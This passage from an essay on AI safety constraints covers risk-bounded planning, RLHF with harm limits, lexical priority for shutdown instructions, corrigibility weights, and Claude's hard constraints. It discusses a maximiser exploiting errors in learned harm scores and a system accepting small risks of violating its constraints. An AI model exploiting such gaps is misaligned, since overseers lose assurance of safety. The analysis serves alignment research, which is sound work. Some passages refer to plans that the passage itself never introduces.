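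Engineers already solve problems of this form. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) describes a program that plans missions for vehicles such as a submarine exploring the oceans of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. A failure, such as a collision, ends the mission, and the plan must keep the probability of failure below a limit. Ayton and Williams let that limit rise with the expected reward, but more slowly as the reward grows. Their program found a policy for a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes. To work that fast, it applies a stricter test than the limit requires, which typically reduced the reward by a few percent in smaller problems. The method assumes that the model of the ocean gives the right risks.

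Researchers have also applied constraints to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train separate models of helpfulness and harm on people's preferences. They optimise the language model for helpfulness under a limit on harm, then test whether the trained system meets that limit with high confidence. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several learned objectives by weighting some and setting minimum scores for the rest. In both cases the constraints are learned from human judgements, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the goal. Passing a high-confidence test on a learned harm score therefore doesn't bound the chance of a disaster that the score fails to recognise.

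A maximiser would tend to exploit such errors, as it tends to exploit errors in a world model. Choosing among the allowed plans with a quantilizer would reduce this effect, but would also lower expected utility somewhat.

Another way to combine goals with safety is to rank them, so that no gain in a lower goal can make up for a loss in a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the system's task. A system that gave absolute priority to avoiding extinction would choose C, sacrificing everything between bare survival and the status quo to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk. That seems too much to give up, so strict ranking is better suited to instructions a system can fully obey than to risks it can only reduce.

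*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above a bounded task reward, using large gaps between their weights. The paper bounds the probability of a safety violation even when the system learns each of these values with some error. The task reward has to be bounded because a large enough reward could outweigh any finite gap. Even with a bounded reward, the system may still accept small risks of a violation. For example, if the penalty for a violation is 1,000 times the largest possible task reward, a risk below 1 in 1,000 can be worth taking.

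Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models include a short list of "hard constraints" that forbid actions such as helping an attempt to kill most of humanity. Claude is meant to filter out these actions first and weigh other considerations only among the rest. Marklund and colleagues would call the constraints deontological, because they judge actions directly instead of outcomes. They apply mainly when Claude knows that an action falls into a forbidden category or thinks it "quite likely", so they are not a probability bound. Plan A isn't an attempt to kill anyone, and 3% isn't "quite likely", so the hard constraints wouldn't exclude it, and Claude would have to use its broader judgement to reject it.

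*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) also recommends filtering first and optimising afterwards, and raises the possibility that no action passes the filter. Anthropic avoids this problem because its constraints restrict only what Claude does, so Claude can always comply by refusing. A limit on outcomes doesn't guarantee that any option complies. If the limit on the probability of extinction were 1 in 10 million, all three plans would fail, and so would doing nothing if unchecked warming carried a greater risk than that. The designer would then need a second rule for choosing among forbidden options, such as taking the one with the lowest risk.
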